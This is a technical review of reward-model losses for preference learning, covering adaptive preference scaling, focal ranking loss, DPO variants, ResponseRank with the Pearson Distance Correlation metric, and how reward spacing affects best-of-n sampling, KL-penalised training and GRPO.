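|---|---|---|---|
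| 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| 79% | 1.32 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 81% | 1.45 | 7.25 | 1.50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 23.0 | 14.6 |

This is roughly what Song and colleagues wanted, since closely matched stories get similar rewards and "Wellington" gets a much higher reward than "Auckland". But the proposition takes $p$ as given, and Hong and colleagues point out that a developer doesn't know it. With one label per pair, the observed share for the preferred response is always 100%.

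### The scale depends only on the gap

The scale seems to add information about each pair, but the loss computes it from $d$ alone. The following derivation is not in Hong and colleagues' paper, though it needs only their formula. The best $t$ makes $H(\sigma(d/t))$ equal to $-\rho$. For $\rho = -0.5$ this means $|d|/t \approx 1.39$, so the scale is 0.72 times the size of the gap, within its limits. Putting this back into the loss removes $t$:

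$$\ell^*(d) \approx \begin{cases} -0.1\log\sigma(10d) - 0.05 & \text{for } |d| < 0.14,\\ -0.2\,d & \text{for } 0.14 \le d \le 6.9,\\ -0.8\,d & \text{for } -6.9 \le d \le -0.14,\\ -5\log\sigma(d/5) - 2.5 & \text{for } |d| > 6.9. \end{cases}$$

This convex loss is the same for every pair. Training with it directly would give the same updates, apart from small errors in the Newton steps, because at the best $t$ a small change in $t$ doesn't affect the loss. A developer could therefore leave out the scales and the inner loop. The quadratic version also reduces to a fixed loss, with a different formula.

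The straight section explains the jump in Proposition 3.1. For gaps between 0.14 and 6.9, the net push on a pair is about $p - 0.8$, regardless of the gap. Across that range, the push is therefore positive at 81% agreement and negative at 79%. It is very weak in both cases, so a short training run might not move either pair far.

Since $-\ell^*$ is one fixed utility, the earlier argument for collapse applies. For four responses with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum is about $(1, 0.96, 0.04, 0)$, which is more polarised than the optimum for the log-sigmoid with $c = 4$. If the rewards could range from 0 to 30, the optimum would be nearly evenly spaced. For three responses, the straight section lets the middle reward take any value between 0.14 and 0.86. Different prompts could then keep different middle rewards, but the loss doesn't favour one value for stories and another for factual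 questions.

If the reward model gives clear and ambiguous pairs different gaps, the difference must therefore come from labels that disagree or from what the network learned on other pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on outside evidence of preference strength, similarly describes Hong and colleagues' method as adapting implicitly, much as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can learn preference strength without being given it.

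The proposition also covers only one pair at a time, and its target gaps don't add up across three or more stories. Suppose 79% of labellers prefer story A to B and 79% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 93% then prefer A to C. The target gap is 0.13 for each neighbouring pair but 13.2 for A and C. No three rewards can meet all of these targets. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best compromise puts A about 12.5 above C, with B near the middle. The gap between A and B is then about 6 instead of 0.13, although the labellers are no surer about that pair.

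### Simulated robots

Hong and colleagues first tested the method on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, three simulated robots from the PyBullet physics simulator. Each robot has a known true reward for moving well, which the researchers used to label pairs of short movement segments. They trained a small reward model on the labels and a policy on the reward model. They alternated these steps for 3 million timesteps and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

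The table gives the policies' returns (the total true reward they collected). The researchers chose each method's settings in two ways, by the policy's return and by the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ordered correctly. The second way takes less compute and is the only one available when the true reward is unknown. Segments are 1 or 25 timesteps long.

| Robot, segment length | Ordinary loss, chosen by return | Adaptive loss, chosen by return | Ordinary loss, chosen by accuracy | Adaptive loss, chosen by accuracy |
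|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 1 | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant, 1 | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper, 1 | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,576 | 2,690 | 2,564 | 2,609 |
| Ant, 25 | 2,833 | 2,960 | 2,738 | 2,917 |
| Hopper, 25 | 883 | 1,026 | 797 | 1,026 |

The adaptive loss gave a higher return in all twelve comparisons. When the researchers chose settings by return, it led by 4% to 28%. Part of the lead may come from a wider search, because the adaptive loss has extra settings and its grid was six times as large. The best result from a larger search tends to be higher even if the method is no better. Averaging over 10 seeds reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

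Hong and colleagues also claim that, with their adaptive loss, a developer can choose a reward model by accuracy and still get a good policy. The evidence is mixed. For segments of one timestep, choosing by accuracy reduced HalfCheetah's return by 4% with the ordinary loss and by less than 1% with the adaptive one. Ant's return fell by between 5% and 6% with either loss, and Hopper's fell by a third even with the adaptive loss. For the longer segments, HalfCheetah's return fell more with the adaptive loss (3%) than with the ordinary one. Accuracy was also a poor guide to which loss to use. In the accuracy-chosen runs with longer segments, the ordinary loss gave higher accuracy but lower return than the adaptive loss on all three robots.

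The labels in these experiments followed the true reward exactly, so no pair had an uncertain preference in the sense of Proposition 3.1. On Ant, the learned scale still rose steadily with the true difference in reward. By the derivation above, the scale is the learned gap multiplied by a constant and cut off at the limits. The result therefore means that the reward model learned wider gaps for pairs whose true rewards differed more, which a model trained with the ordinary loss can also do.

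A more informative plot compares the learned gaps under the two losses. On Ant, the adaptive loss gave smaller gaps than the ordinary loss to ambiguous pairs and larger gaps to clear pairs. The smaller gaps are expected from the formula. The larger ones are harder to explain if the plot uses the settings chosen for the best return on Ant, $t_{\max} = 1$ and $\rho_0 = 0.1$, because the two losses then differ only by a constant for every gap above about 0.94. The adaptive reward model also trained for five epochs at each stage, compared with one for the ordinary model, and at a fifth of the learning rate, which could account for some of the difference in gaps.

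### Summaries and dialogue

The other experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO instead defines the reward of a response as a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Hong and colleagues used their loss in DPO and called the result Ada-DPO.

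They trained Llama-2 7B, an open language model, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply to users in single-turn dialogues. The dialogue comparisons came from Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless responses. The baselines were ordinary DPO; IPO, whose loss is meant to prevent overfitting; and SLiC-HF, whose loss stops widening a gap once it exceeds 1. For each task, a Claude model compared the policy's responses with the starting model's on 800 test prompts. A response counted as a win only if Claude preferred it in both presentation orders.

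Ada-DPO had the highest win rate on both tasks when the researchers chose settings by win rate, and it clearly beat DPO when they chose by accuracy. They show these results as bar charts and give exact figures only for the quadratic version on dialogue, which won 56.0% of its comparisons, while DPO won 53.4%. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. They ran only one seed per setting. The judge is Claude 3 in the final version of the paper but Claude 2 in Hong and colleagues' June 2024 preprint, although both versions report the same two win rates.

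Two pairs of summaries illustrate how the loss affects rewards. In the first pair, one summary is clear and the rejected one repeats the word "obnoxiously" over and over. The reward gap was 1.13 under DPO and 30.4 under Ada-DPO. In the second pair, the summaries are nearly the same, and the gaps were 0.385 under DPO and 0.031 under Ada-DPO. The absolute gaps may not be comparable between methods, because Ada-DPO absorbs $\beta$ into its scales, but the ratios are comparable. The first pair's gap was about 3 times the second's under DPO and about 980 times under Ada-DPO.

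These language models trained for a single epoch, far from interpolation, which is the setting where the case for the method is strongest. As with early stopping, the reward gaps can then reflect how often labellers would agree, which the network estimates from similar pairs. The adaptive loss exaggerates these gaps. Hong and colleagues could check the learned scales independently because the summarisation data include the labellers' confidence, rated from 1 to 4. The average learned scale rose with confidence, but only from about 3.0 to about 3.6, on a range of 0.1 to 4. So the model learned a little about preference strength from labels that recorded only the order. The loss also exaggerates the network's mistakes, because it handles a pair the same way whether the preference is clear or the network only scores it as clear.

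### InternLM2's loss and its limits on rewards

A reward model can also do the opposite and stop widening gaps early. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, describe an open language model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, whose reward model trained on up to 2.4 million pairs. They were concerned that easy pairs would dominate training and that the model would overfit to them. They therefore multiplied the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as a pair becomes easier. If $P = \sigma(d)$ is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice, their focal ranking loss is

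$$-\big(1 - 2\max(0, P - \tfrac12)\big)^{\gamma}\log P, \qquad \gamma = 2.$$

The factor is 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and $4(1-P)^2$ for a correctly ordered one, where it falls from 0.29 at a gap of 1 to 0.009 at a gap of 3. The next table shows the resulting push, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. The adaptive loss has the same settings as in the derivation.

| Gap | Ordinary loss | Adaptive loss | Focal ranking loss |
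|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.12 | almost 0 |

The focal loss pushes hardest on pairs that the model has only just put in the right order. Up to a gap of about 0.8, it pushes harder than the ordinary loss because widening the gap also shrinks the factor. Beyond that, the push weakens quickly. The focal loss therefore separates responses with similar rewards but has little effect on those already far apart, which favours evenly spread rewards. The adaptive loss keeps pushing distant responses apart.

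The second part of InternLM2's loss keeps each reward $r$ between −5 and 5 by adding a penalty of $-\lambda\big(\log(r+5) + \log(5-r)\big)$, with $\lambda = 0.02$. The penalty is almost flat when $r$ is near zero and rises without limit as $r$ approaches −5 or 5. Cai and colleagues introduced it so that reward models from different training runs would have similar ranges, which saved them from retuning the reinforcement learning each time.

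Together, the two terms make the optimal reward gap finite even for a pair with a single label. If the penalty counts once for each of the two responses, the optimal gap is about 2.8, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary loss with the same penalty. The range affects how evenly the rewards are spread more than the focal factor does. A range of 10 with $c = 1$ is equivalent to a range of 1 with $c = 10$, which already gave nearly even spacing in lists of four. With the penalty, both the focal and the ordinary loss give rewards of about $(1, 0.66, 0.34, 0)$ after rescaling.

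All pairs have the same target gap of 2.8, so the rewards would still collapse if training reached the optimum. Cai and colleagues trained for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. They also put a different instruction before the prompt for each domain, such as dialogue or mathematics, so that one reward model could handle conflicting preferences. The instruction identifies the kind of prompt being scored, much like the added phrase in the LongForm test, but the loss doesn't favor a different reward distribution in each domain.

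### Later methods

Most later work on separate scales concerns DPO, where $\beta$ corresponds to $1/t$. The methods differ in where the scale comes from, and its source determines whether a method adds anything that a fixed loss lacks.

In 2024, the same year as adaptive preference scaling, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, reported that the best $\beta$ depends on how informative the pairs are. Their method sets $\beta$ for each training batch. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives the rule as

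$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\big(1 + m(\bar h - h_0)\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the batch's average reward gap under the current policy, $h_0$ is a threshold and $m$ is between 0 and 1. With $m = 0.5$, a batch whose average gap is 1 above the threshold gets a $\beta$ half as large again. The scale thus depends on the other pairs that happen to be in the batch, but it still contains no information from outside the model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets $\beta$ for each pair by checking how the relative likelihood of the two responses changes when $\beta$ changes slightly. This is no longer a function of the gap alone, though the information again comes from the network in training.

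*Margin Adaptive DPO* uses a separate reward model to control each pair individually. This adds outside information, but if the reward model had collapsed, the gaps between its rewards would reflect only the ranks of the responses.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) is closer to the prompt-aware proposal. Before training, strong language models read each comparison and assign it a $\beta$. These values are meant to give clear pairs about facts or safety more influence on the policy than ambiguous pairs about style. Because $\beta$ depends on what the prompt and responses mean, two pairs with the same gap can have different losses. But on single pairs with one label each, the method has the same limit as the prompt-aware utility, because the assigned scales change only how fast each gap grows.

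*AdaDPO* (2026) is a different method from Ada-DPO, despite the similar name. It changes $\beta$ only for the preferred response, using a ratio calculated during training and capped at 2. It was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback preference dataset, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Like Hong and colleagues' method, it needs no labels beyond which of the two responses is preferred.

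## Learning how strongly people prefer a response

The adaptive loss calculates each pair's scale from the reward gap, so it adds no information beyond what the network has already learned. A developer can instead give the reward model outside evidence of preference strength, such as annotators' grades, how much they agree, or how long they take to decide.

Preference strength can also suggest which of two responses is better when nobody has compared them directly. If annotators strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C.

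### Grades and margins

The simplest approach is to ask annotators. They can grade a preference as slight or clear, mark its strength on a slider, or choose which of two comparisons was easier. *ResponseRank* cautions that this takes extra work and that people can struggle to judge their own certainty.

Developers can turn the grades into margins. A margin $m$ is an extra lead that the loss demands of the preferred response:

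$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m).$$

Meta used a loss of this kind for Llama 2 in 2023, with larger margins for stronger preferences. At a reward gap of 1, the gradient that widens the gap has a magnitude of 0.27 with no margin and 0.73 with a margin of 2.

Margins can prevent reward collapse, because two prompts with different grades no longer have the same objective. Take three responses with rewards between 0 and 4. Suppose the labeller slightly prefers the first to the second (a margin of 0) and strongly prefers the second to the third (a margin of 2). The top and bottom rewards are 4 and 0, and the middle reward $r$ settles where the two pushes on it balance:

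$$\sigma(r-4) = \sigma(2-r).$$

This gives $r = 3$, so the rewards are $(4, 3, 0)$. Without margins they would be $(4, 2, 0)$. The two gaps differ by the same amount as the two margins.

With two responses per prompt and bounded rewards, margins don't change the optimum, since the gap is always as wide as the range allows. Margins work better when rewards are unbounded. If each training step moves the gap in proportion to the slope of the loss, then after a long time $t$ the gap is about $m + \log t$. By the time a pair without a margin has a gap of 5, a pair with a margin of 2 has a gap of about 7, and the difference stays at about 2 as both gaps keep growing.

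The measured benefit of the margin is modest. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that named reward collapse, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 21,000 graded pairs. Their training rule, described below, differs from the loss above, but the margin has the same role. The preferred response had to lead by more than 1 if annotators had called it "much better", and by any amount if they had called it "better". The margin raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 72.9% to 74.0%. On the smaller benchmark, the gain was about six of 350 pairs. Leaving out the pairs with the weakest grades helped more, raising the average from 70.7% to 72.9%.

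### Ranking the comparisons

Grades and response times from different people may not be comparable, because one annotator's "much better" may be another's "better", and some people read slowly. *ResponseRank*, by Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore uses only the order of preference strengths, and only within groups of comparisons where the grades or response times are likely to have a consistent meaning.

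A group might contain all the comparisons that one annotator made. The method ranks them from strongest preference to weakest, for example by response time, shortest first. It ends the ranking with an anchor, an imaginary comparison whose reward gap is fixed at zero.

The reward model then learns to reproduce this ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking by drawing one item at a time, and the chance of drawing an item is proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is its strength. Here the items are comparisons, and $s_j$ is the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response in comparison $j$. For $k$ comparisons, the probability of the observed ranking is

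$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is the anchor, $e^0$. Training minimises $-\log P$. Because the anchor comes last, a wrongly ordered pair (one with a negative gap) makes the observed ranking less likely. The model therefore learns both the direction and the strength of preferences from one formula.

If a group contains a single comparison, the formula becomes $e^{s}/(1+e^{s}) = \sigma(s)$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability. A developer can therefore train as usual on any comparison that lacks a strength signal by putting it in its own group.

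Suppose an annotator took two seconds to prefer "Wellington" to "Auckland" and nine seconds to choose between two stories. If the reward gaps are 2 for the cities and 0.5 for the stories, the probability of the ranking is $0.74 \times 0.62 \approx 0.46$, and the loss is 0.78. If the gaps are swapped, the probability is about 0.14 and the loss is 1.93. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases, because it adds up a separate term for each gap, and swapping the gaps doesn't change the sum.

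A short calculation shows what would happen at interpolation. Suppose every comparison comes from a different prompt and all rewards lie between 0 and 4. In a group of two, the stronger comparison gets the full gap of 4, and the weaker one gets

$$\tfrac12\log(e^4+1) \approx 2.0.$$

The ordinary loss would give both pairs a gap of 4. ResponseRank can separate the cities by more than the stories even with only two responses per prompt, which a prompt-aware utility can't do.

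However, the optimal gaps are the same for every group of two comparisons, so a comparison's gap depends only on its rank within the group. Two stories of similar quality would get a gap of 4 if the stories in the other comparison were even closer in quality. This resembles reward collapse, but the ranking of comparisons does contain information about preference strength. In larger groups the gaps can take more values, so it matters less which comparisons are grouped together.

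### The Pearson Distance Correlation

Accuracy can't show whether a reward model has learned preference strength, because it counts only whether pairs are in the right order. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) for this purpose. If $u$ is the true reward, $\hat u$ is the learned reward, and $X$ and $X'$ are two responses drawn at random, then

$$\mathrm{PDC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big).$$

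A PDC of 1 means the learned distances increase linearly with the true ones, and a PDC of 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the PDC. The PDC needs to be used alongside accuracy because it ignores order, so even rewards in reverse order can have a PDC of 1.

Take a factual prompt with two right answers and two wrong ones, so the true rewards are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. A collapsed reward model gives them evenly spaced rewards, $(1, 0.67, 0.33, 0)$. Both right answers score above both wrong ones, so accuracy is perfect. The distances for the six pairs are:

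| Pair | True distance | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.33 |

Their correlation is 0.63. If only one of the four answers were right, it would be 0.45.

Neither value is near 0, even though the learned distances depend on rank alone. In any correctly ordered list, the first and last responses are the furthest apart, which is enough to produce a positive correlation. A PDC above 0 therefore doesn't rule out reward collapse. A better test is whether a reward model has a higher PDC than rewards based only on rank. With one pair per prompt and complete collapse, all the learned gaps are equal, so the correlation is undefined.

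The PDC would suit the length experiment, where the reward curves were judged by eye even though the true rewards were known. The next table gives the PDC of the optimal rewards calculated earlier, for a list of eight. The true rewards are evenly spaced for the open-ended question and form two equal clusters for the closed-ended one.

| Utility as trained | PDC, open-ended | PDC, closed-ended |
|---|---|---|
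| $z$ | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| log-sigmoid, $c = 4$ | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| $-1/z$, smoothed | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| prompt-aware | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Calculating the PDC from the learned rewards would give a number for each curve. The word counts could serve as the true rewards as they are, because rescaling them doesn't change the PDC.

For human preferences, where the true rewards are unknown, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset and treating its rewards as the truth when testing models trained on less data. This wouldn't detect reward collapse if the first model's rewards had collapsed too.

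### Simulated response times

Kaufmann and colleagues simulated the annotators so that they could compare the learned rewards with true ones. In each run, a random neural network assigned true rewards to objects with 20 attributes, and a smaller network learned from 50 comparisons. The average response time was $10/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the true difference in reward, so close decisions took longer. The comparisons fell into five groups, each with its own random speed, as if five annotators had made them.

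In the first version, the choices and times had no noise. In the second, both were noisy. In the third, they came from the drift-diffusion model, a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. About 8% of the choices in the second and third versions contradicted the true rewards. The table shows averages over 100 runs, with the PDC first and accuracy second.

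| Training method | No noise | Noisy choices and times | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.50, 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 0.67, 82.1% | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.56, 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, groups ignored | 0.42, 73.3% | 0.38, 71.0% | 0.33, 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 0.27, 69.0% | 0.26, 67.3% | 0.23, 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61–83% of the data. The gain was smallest under drift-diffusion, where response times were the least reliable indicator of preference strength.

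The control with shuffled times shows that the gain came from the signal, not from the shape of the loss. Shuffled times gave much worse results than no times, because the loss trained the network to reproduce false preference strengths. Ignoring the groups did less damage but still left ResponseRank below Bradley-Terry, although the paper's text describes that version as slightly better.

Using the times directly is even riskier. Another model was trained to predict reward differences from response times and was given the exact formula behind the simulated times. It had the highest PDC, 0.70, when all five groups had the same speed and there was no noise. When the speeds differed, its PDC fell to 0.23, while ResponseRank's stayed at about 0.67.

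Bradley-Terry reached a PDC of about 0.5 even though its training data contained no preference strengths, so the network must have inferred something about distances from the order of many related objects. Early stopping relies on the same generalisation.

### Human preferences and control tasks

The language test used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs, each judged by four people. Kaufmann and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and tried several signals of preference strength. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 runs. Training lasted three epochs except where stated.

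| Training method | Strength signal | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | none | 52.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, two epochs | none | 51.1% |
| ResponseRank | random | 47.7% |
| ResponseRank | response time | 47.2% |
| ResponseRank | stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2% |
| ResponseRank | agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

In this dataset, response times were no better than random numbers. They mostly reflected how much there was to read, correlating with the length of the texts (0.47 for the typical annotator) but hardly at all with agreement (−0.08). They also included the time annotators spent rating several qualities and justifying their choices, so a simpler form might produce more useful times.

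Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. The gains were mainly in safety, mathematics and Ties. Ties, which consists of questions with several correct answers, is the most relevant of the three to reward collapse.

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's score with about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring agreement required four people to judge each pair, so it needed about 2.8 times as many judgements. The gain also depended on clean agreement scores. When the researchers shuffled half of them, ResponseRank with its usual groups of up to five comparisons fell below Bradley-Terry. Groups of two were more robust to noise but gained less from clean data.

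Bradley-Terry can also use agreement, through soft labels. The researchers set the label to $0.5 + A/2$, where $A$ is the agreement score, with slight preferences counting half. For example, if two annotators clearly prefer a response, one slightly prefers it and one slightly prefers the other, then $A = 0.5$ and the label is 0.75. Like Cohere's soft labels, these give different pairs different target gaps, but they raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. This is possibly because a pair still gets a label of 1, and so has no finite target gap, when all four annotators clearly prefer the same response.

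The last tests used three simulated robots and a driving task in which a car merges onto a highway. The strength signal was the true difference in return between two segments, and the researchers trained policies on the resulting reward models. Each average covers only five runs.

| Task | Return with Bradley-Terry | Return with ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 | 5,345 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 168 |
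| Walker2d | 2,532 | 2,364 |
| Highway merging | 11.6 | 12.1 |

The apparent large improvement on Swimmer has a 95% margin of error of about 200, so it is weak evidence. The driving results are more convincing. ResponseRank achieved higher returns at all four levels of noise added to the true rewards, with 12.0–12.4 compared with 11.2–11.6. The two reward models ordered almost the same share of segments correctly, which suggests that the distances between rewards explain the higher returns.

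### Reward models that write out a judgement

Some newer reward models write a critique of a response before scoring it. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for each judgement. Two groups tested whether this training reward should depend on the size of the score gap, and their results seem to conflict.

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had a model judge each response in a preference pair several times. During training, they rewarded a judgement of the preferred response if its score was above the rejected response's average score, and a judgement of the rejected response if its score was below the preferred response's average. One version gave every such judgement a reward of 1.3. The other gave 1.2 if the gap between the score and the average was at most 2 points, and 1.4 if it was larger. The 8-billion-parameter model's performance collapsed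 late in training with the constant reward but remained stable with the graded one. Jian and colleagues think the model learned shortcuts under the constant reward because even a tiny gap earned the full amount.

Song, Xie and colleagues found the opposite with a 32-billion-parameter model. When the training reward was the sigmoid of the score gap, averaged over the other response's judgements, the scores became increasingly variable until training broke down. A simpler rule worked best, giving +1 if a judgement fell on the correct side of the other response's average score and −1 if it did not. In both studies, "collapse" means that training failed, and neither study compared reward distributions across prompts.

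The training algorithm helps reconcile these results. Both groups used one that takes each judgement's training reward, subtracts the mean reward for judgements of the same response, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. Only differences among those rewards affect the update, and even tiny ones count. The table shows the normalised rewards for four judgements of a preferred response, assuming the other response always gets the same score.

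| Leads of the four judgements | Sigmoid of the gap | Constant | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 3, 4 | −1.3, −0.6, 0.9, 1.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1.6, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

For leads of 5 to 8, the sigmoid is between 0.993 and 0.9997, so the raw rewards are almost equal. Normalising magnifies the differences, and training keeps favouring higher scores. A constant reward has no further effect once every judgement is correct, so small leads can stay small. The two-step reward widens leads to just over 2 and then has no further effect.

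Both failures are thus compatible with a rule that rewards a clear lead but doesn't keep raising the reward as the lead grows. The evidence against constant rewards is the weaker of the two, since the best rule in *IRPM* is also constant on each side of the threshold and remained stable. After normalisation, rewards of +1 and −1 are equivalent to rewards of 1.3 and 0. The models and training data differed, and either could explain why only one pair of rewards failed.

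*PaTaRM* uses the same 2-point threshold for every pair, which adds no information about preference strength, while *IRPM* bases its margin on human grades, which do add some. Where neither rule widens a correct lead further, the gap between two scores depends largely on what the language model wrote about each response.

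## What the shape of the rewards changes in the trained language model

None of the experiments on reward collapse went on to train a policy, so the effect of collapse on the final language model has to be inferred from how developers use the rewards, with help from related experiments. The effect depends on the method, because some methods use only the order of the rewards and others use the distances between them.

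### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest method and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the rewards matters, so $(1, 0.68, 0.32, 0)$ and $(1, 0.9, 0.1, 0)$ lead to the same choice. Reward collapse therefore does no harm here if the reward model still orders new responses correctly.

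Ties are the exception. Under the linear utility, a single right answer among eight shares the top reward with three wrong ones, so best-of-8 sampling returns it only about a quarter of the time. The linear utility, which Song and colleagues recommend for closed-ended prompts, is therefore riskier for this method, while $-1/z$ is safe because it never leaves ties.

### Training with a KL penalty

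Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty does use the distances. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's responses of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $\pi$ is a response's probability under the policy and $\pi_0$ its probability under the starting model. With a penalty weight $\beta$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

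This equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change $\pi^*$, because the constant cancels. A reward gap of $d$ multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{d/\beta}$.

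The table compares the optimal policies for four responses that are equally likely at the start, using the rewards that the linear utility and $-1/z$ give to a list of four. It also shows how often two responses drawn from each policy would differ.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Policy for rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) | Two draws differ | Policy for rewards (1, 0.68, 0.32, 0) | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
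| 1 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.13, 0.13 | 70% | 0.38, 0.28, 0.19, 0.14 | 72% |
| 0.25 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 52% | 0.73, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00, 0.00 | 50% | 0.96, 0.04, 0.00, 0.00 | 8% |

Song and colleagues want evenly spread rewards for stories partly to encourage diverse responses. But at a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.25, these rewards produce less variety than polarised ones, because they make one story clearly the most likely, whereas polarised rewards leave two equally likely. Evenly spread rewards give more variety only when $\beta$ is above about 0.38, where training changes the policy less.

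The best reply is that a real policy chooses among a vast number of possible stories. If these all start equally likely and their rewards follow the limiting distributions for long lists, then at $\beta = 0.25$ evenly spread rewards give a policy with the same entropy as picking uniformly at random from 62% of the stories. For polarised rewards, the figure is 55%. No single story takes most of the probability, because many others have rewards almost as high. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, the figures fall to 27% for evenly spread rewards and 50% for polarised ones, so the reply works only if the penalty is fairly strong.

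One can also reply that polarised rewards preserve variety by treating stories as tied when the labeller never said they were. If the second story is much worse than the best one, the policy shouldn't write it just as often. And if the third story is nearly as good as the second, the polarised rewards shouldn't cut its probability to 1%, when the even rewards leave it at 5%. This is a good argument that graded rewards are more accurate, but it doesn't show that they increase variety.

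Narrowing the range of the rewards increases variety more than changing their spacing does. Shrinking the even rewards to a quarter of their range has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1, so the favourite's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.38. None of the prompt-aware utilities narrows the range, since they all give the best response a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0.

For the closed-ended prompt, the polarised rewards help when two of the four answers are right. At $\beta = 0.25$, the wrong answers have a total probability of 2%, compared with 6% under the even rewards.

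Collapse probably does more damage between prompts than within them. Suppose 99% of labellers prefer "Wellington" to "Auckland" as the capital of New Zealand, and 60% prefer one story to another. With accurate Bradley-Terry rewards, responses that start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the policy would choose "Wellington" 99% of the time and the more popular story 60% of the time. A collapsed reward model trained on these pairs gives both pairs a reward gap of 1. At $\beta = 0.25$, the policy then chooses the preferred response 98% of the time in both cases. With only two responses per prompt, a prompt-aware utility wouldn't prevent this.

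### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It normalises their rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation, as in the training of reward models that write critiques. The results, called advantages, determine how strongly training raises or lowers each response's probability. For the same two lists they are:

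| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | 1.33, 0.48, −0.48, −1.33 |

GRPO therefore removes the level and scale of each prompt's rewards but keeps their shape. The top two stories get the same push when rewards are polarised, but the best story gets nearly three times the push of the runner-up when rewards are evenly spread.

The difference grows as training continues, because GRPO keeps drawing new groups. Suppose the policy now writes only stories from the top half of the original range. Under polarised rewards, these stories all get 1, so the advantages are zero and the rewards no longer change the policy. Under even rewards, a new group might get 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Its advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, almost the same as before, so training continues to favour the best of the remaining stories. Only the KL penalty, if there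 is one, limits how far this moves the policy.

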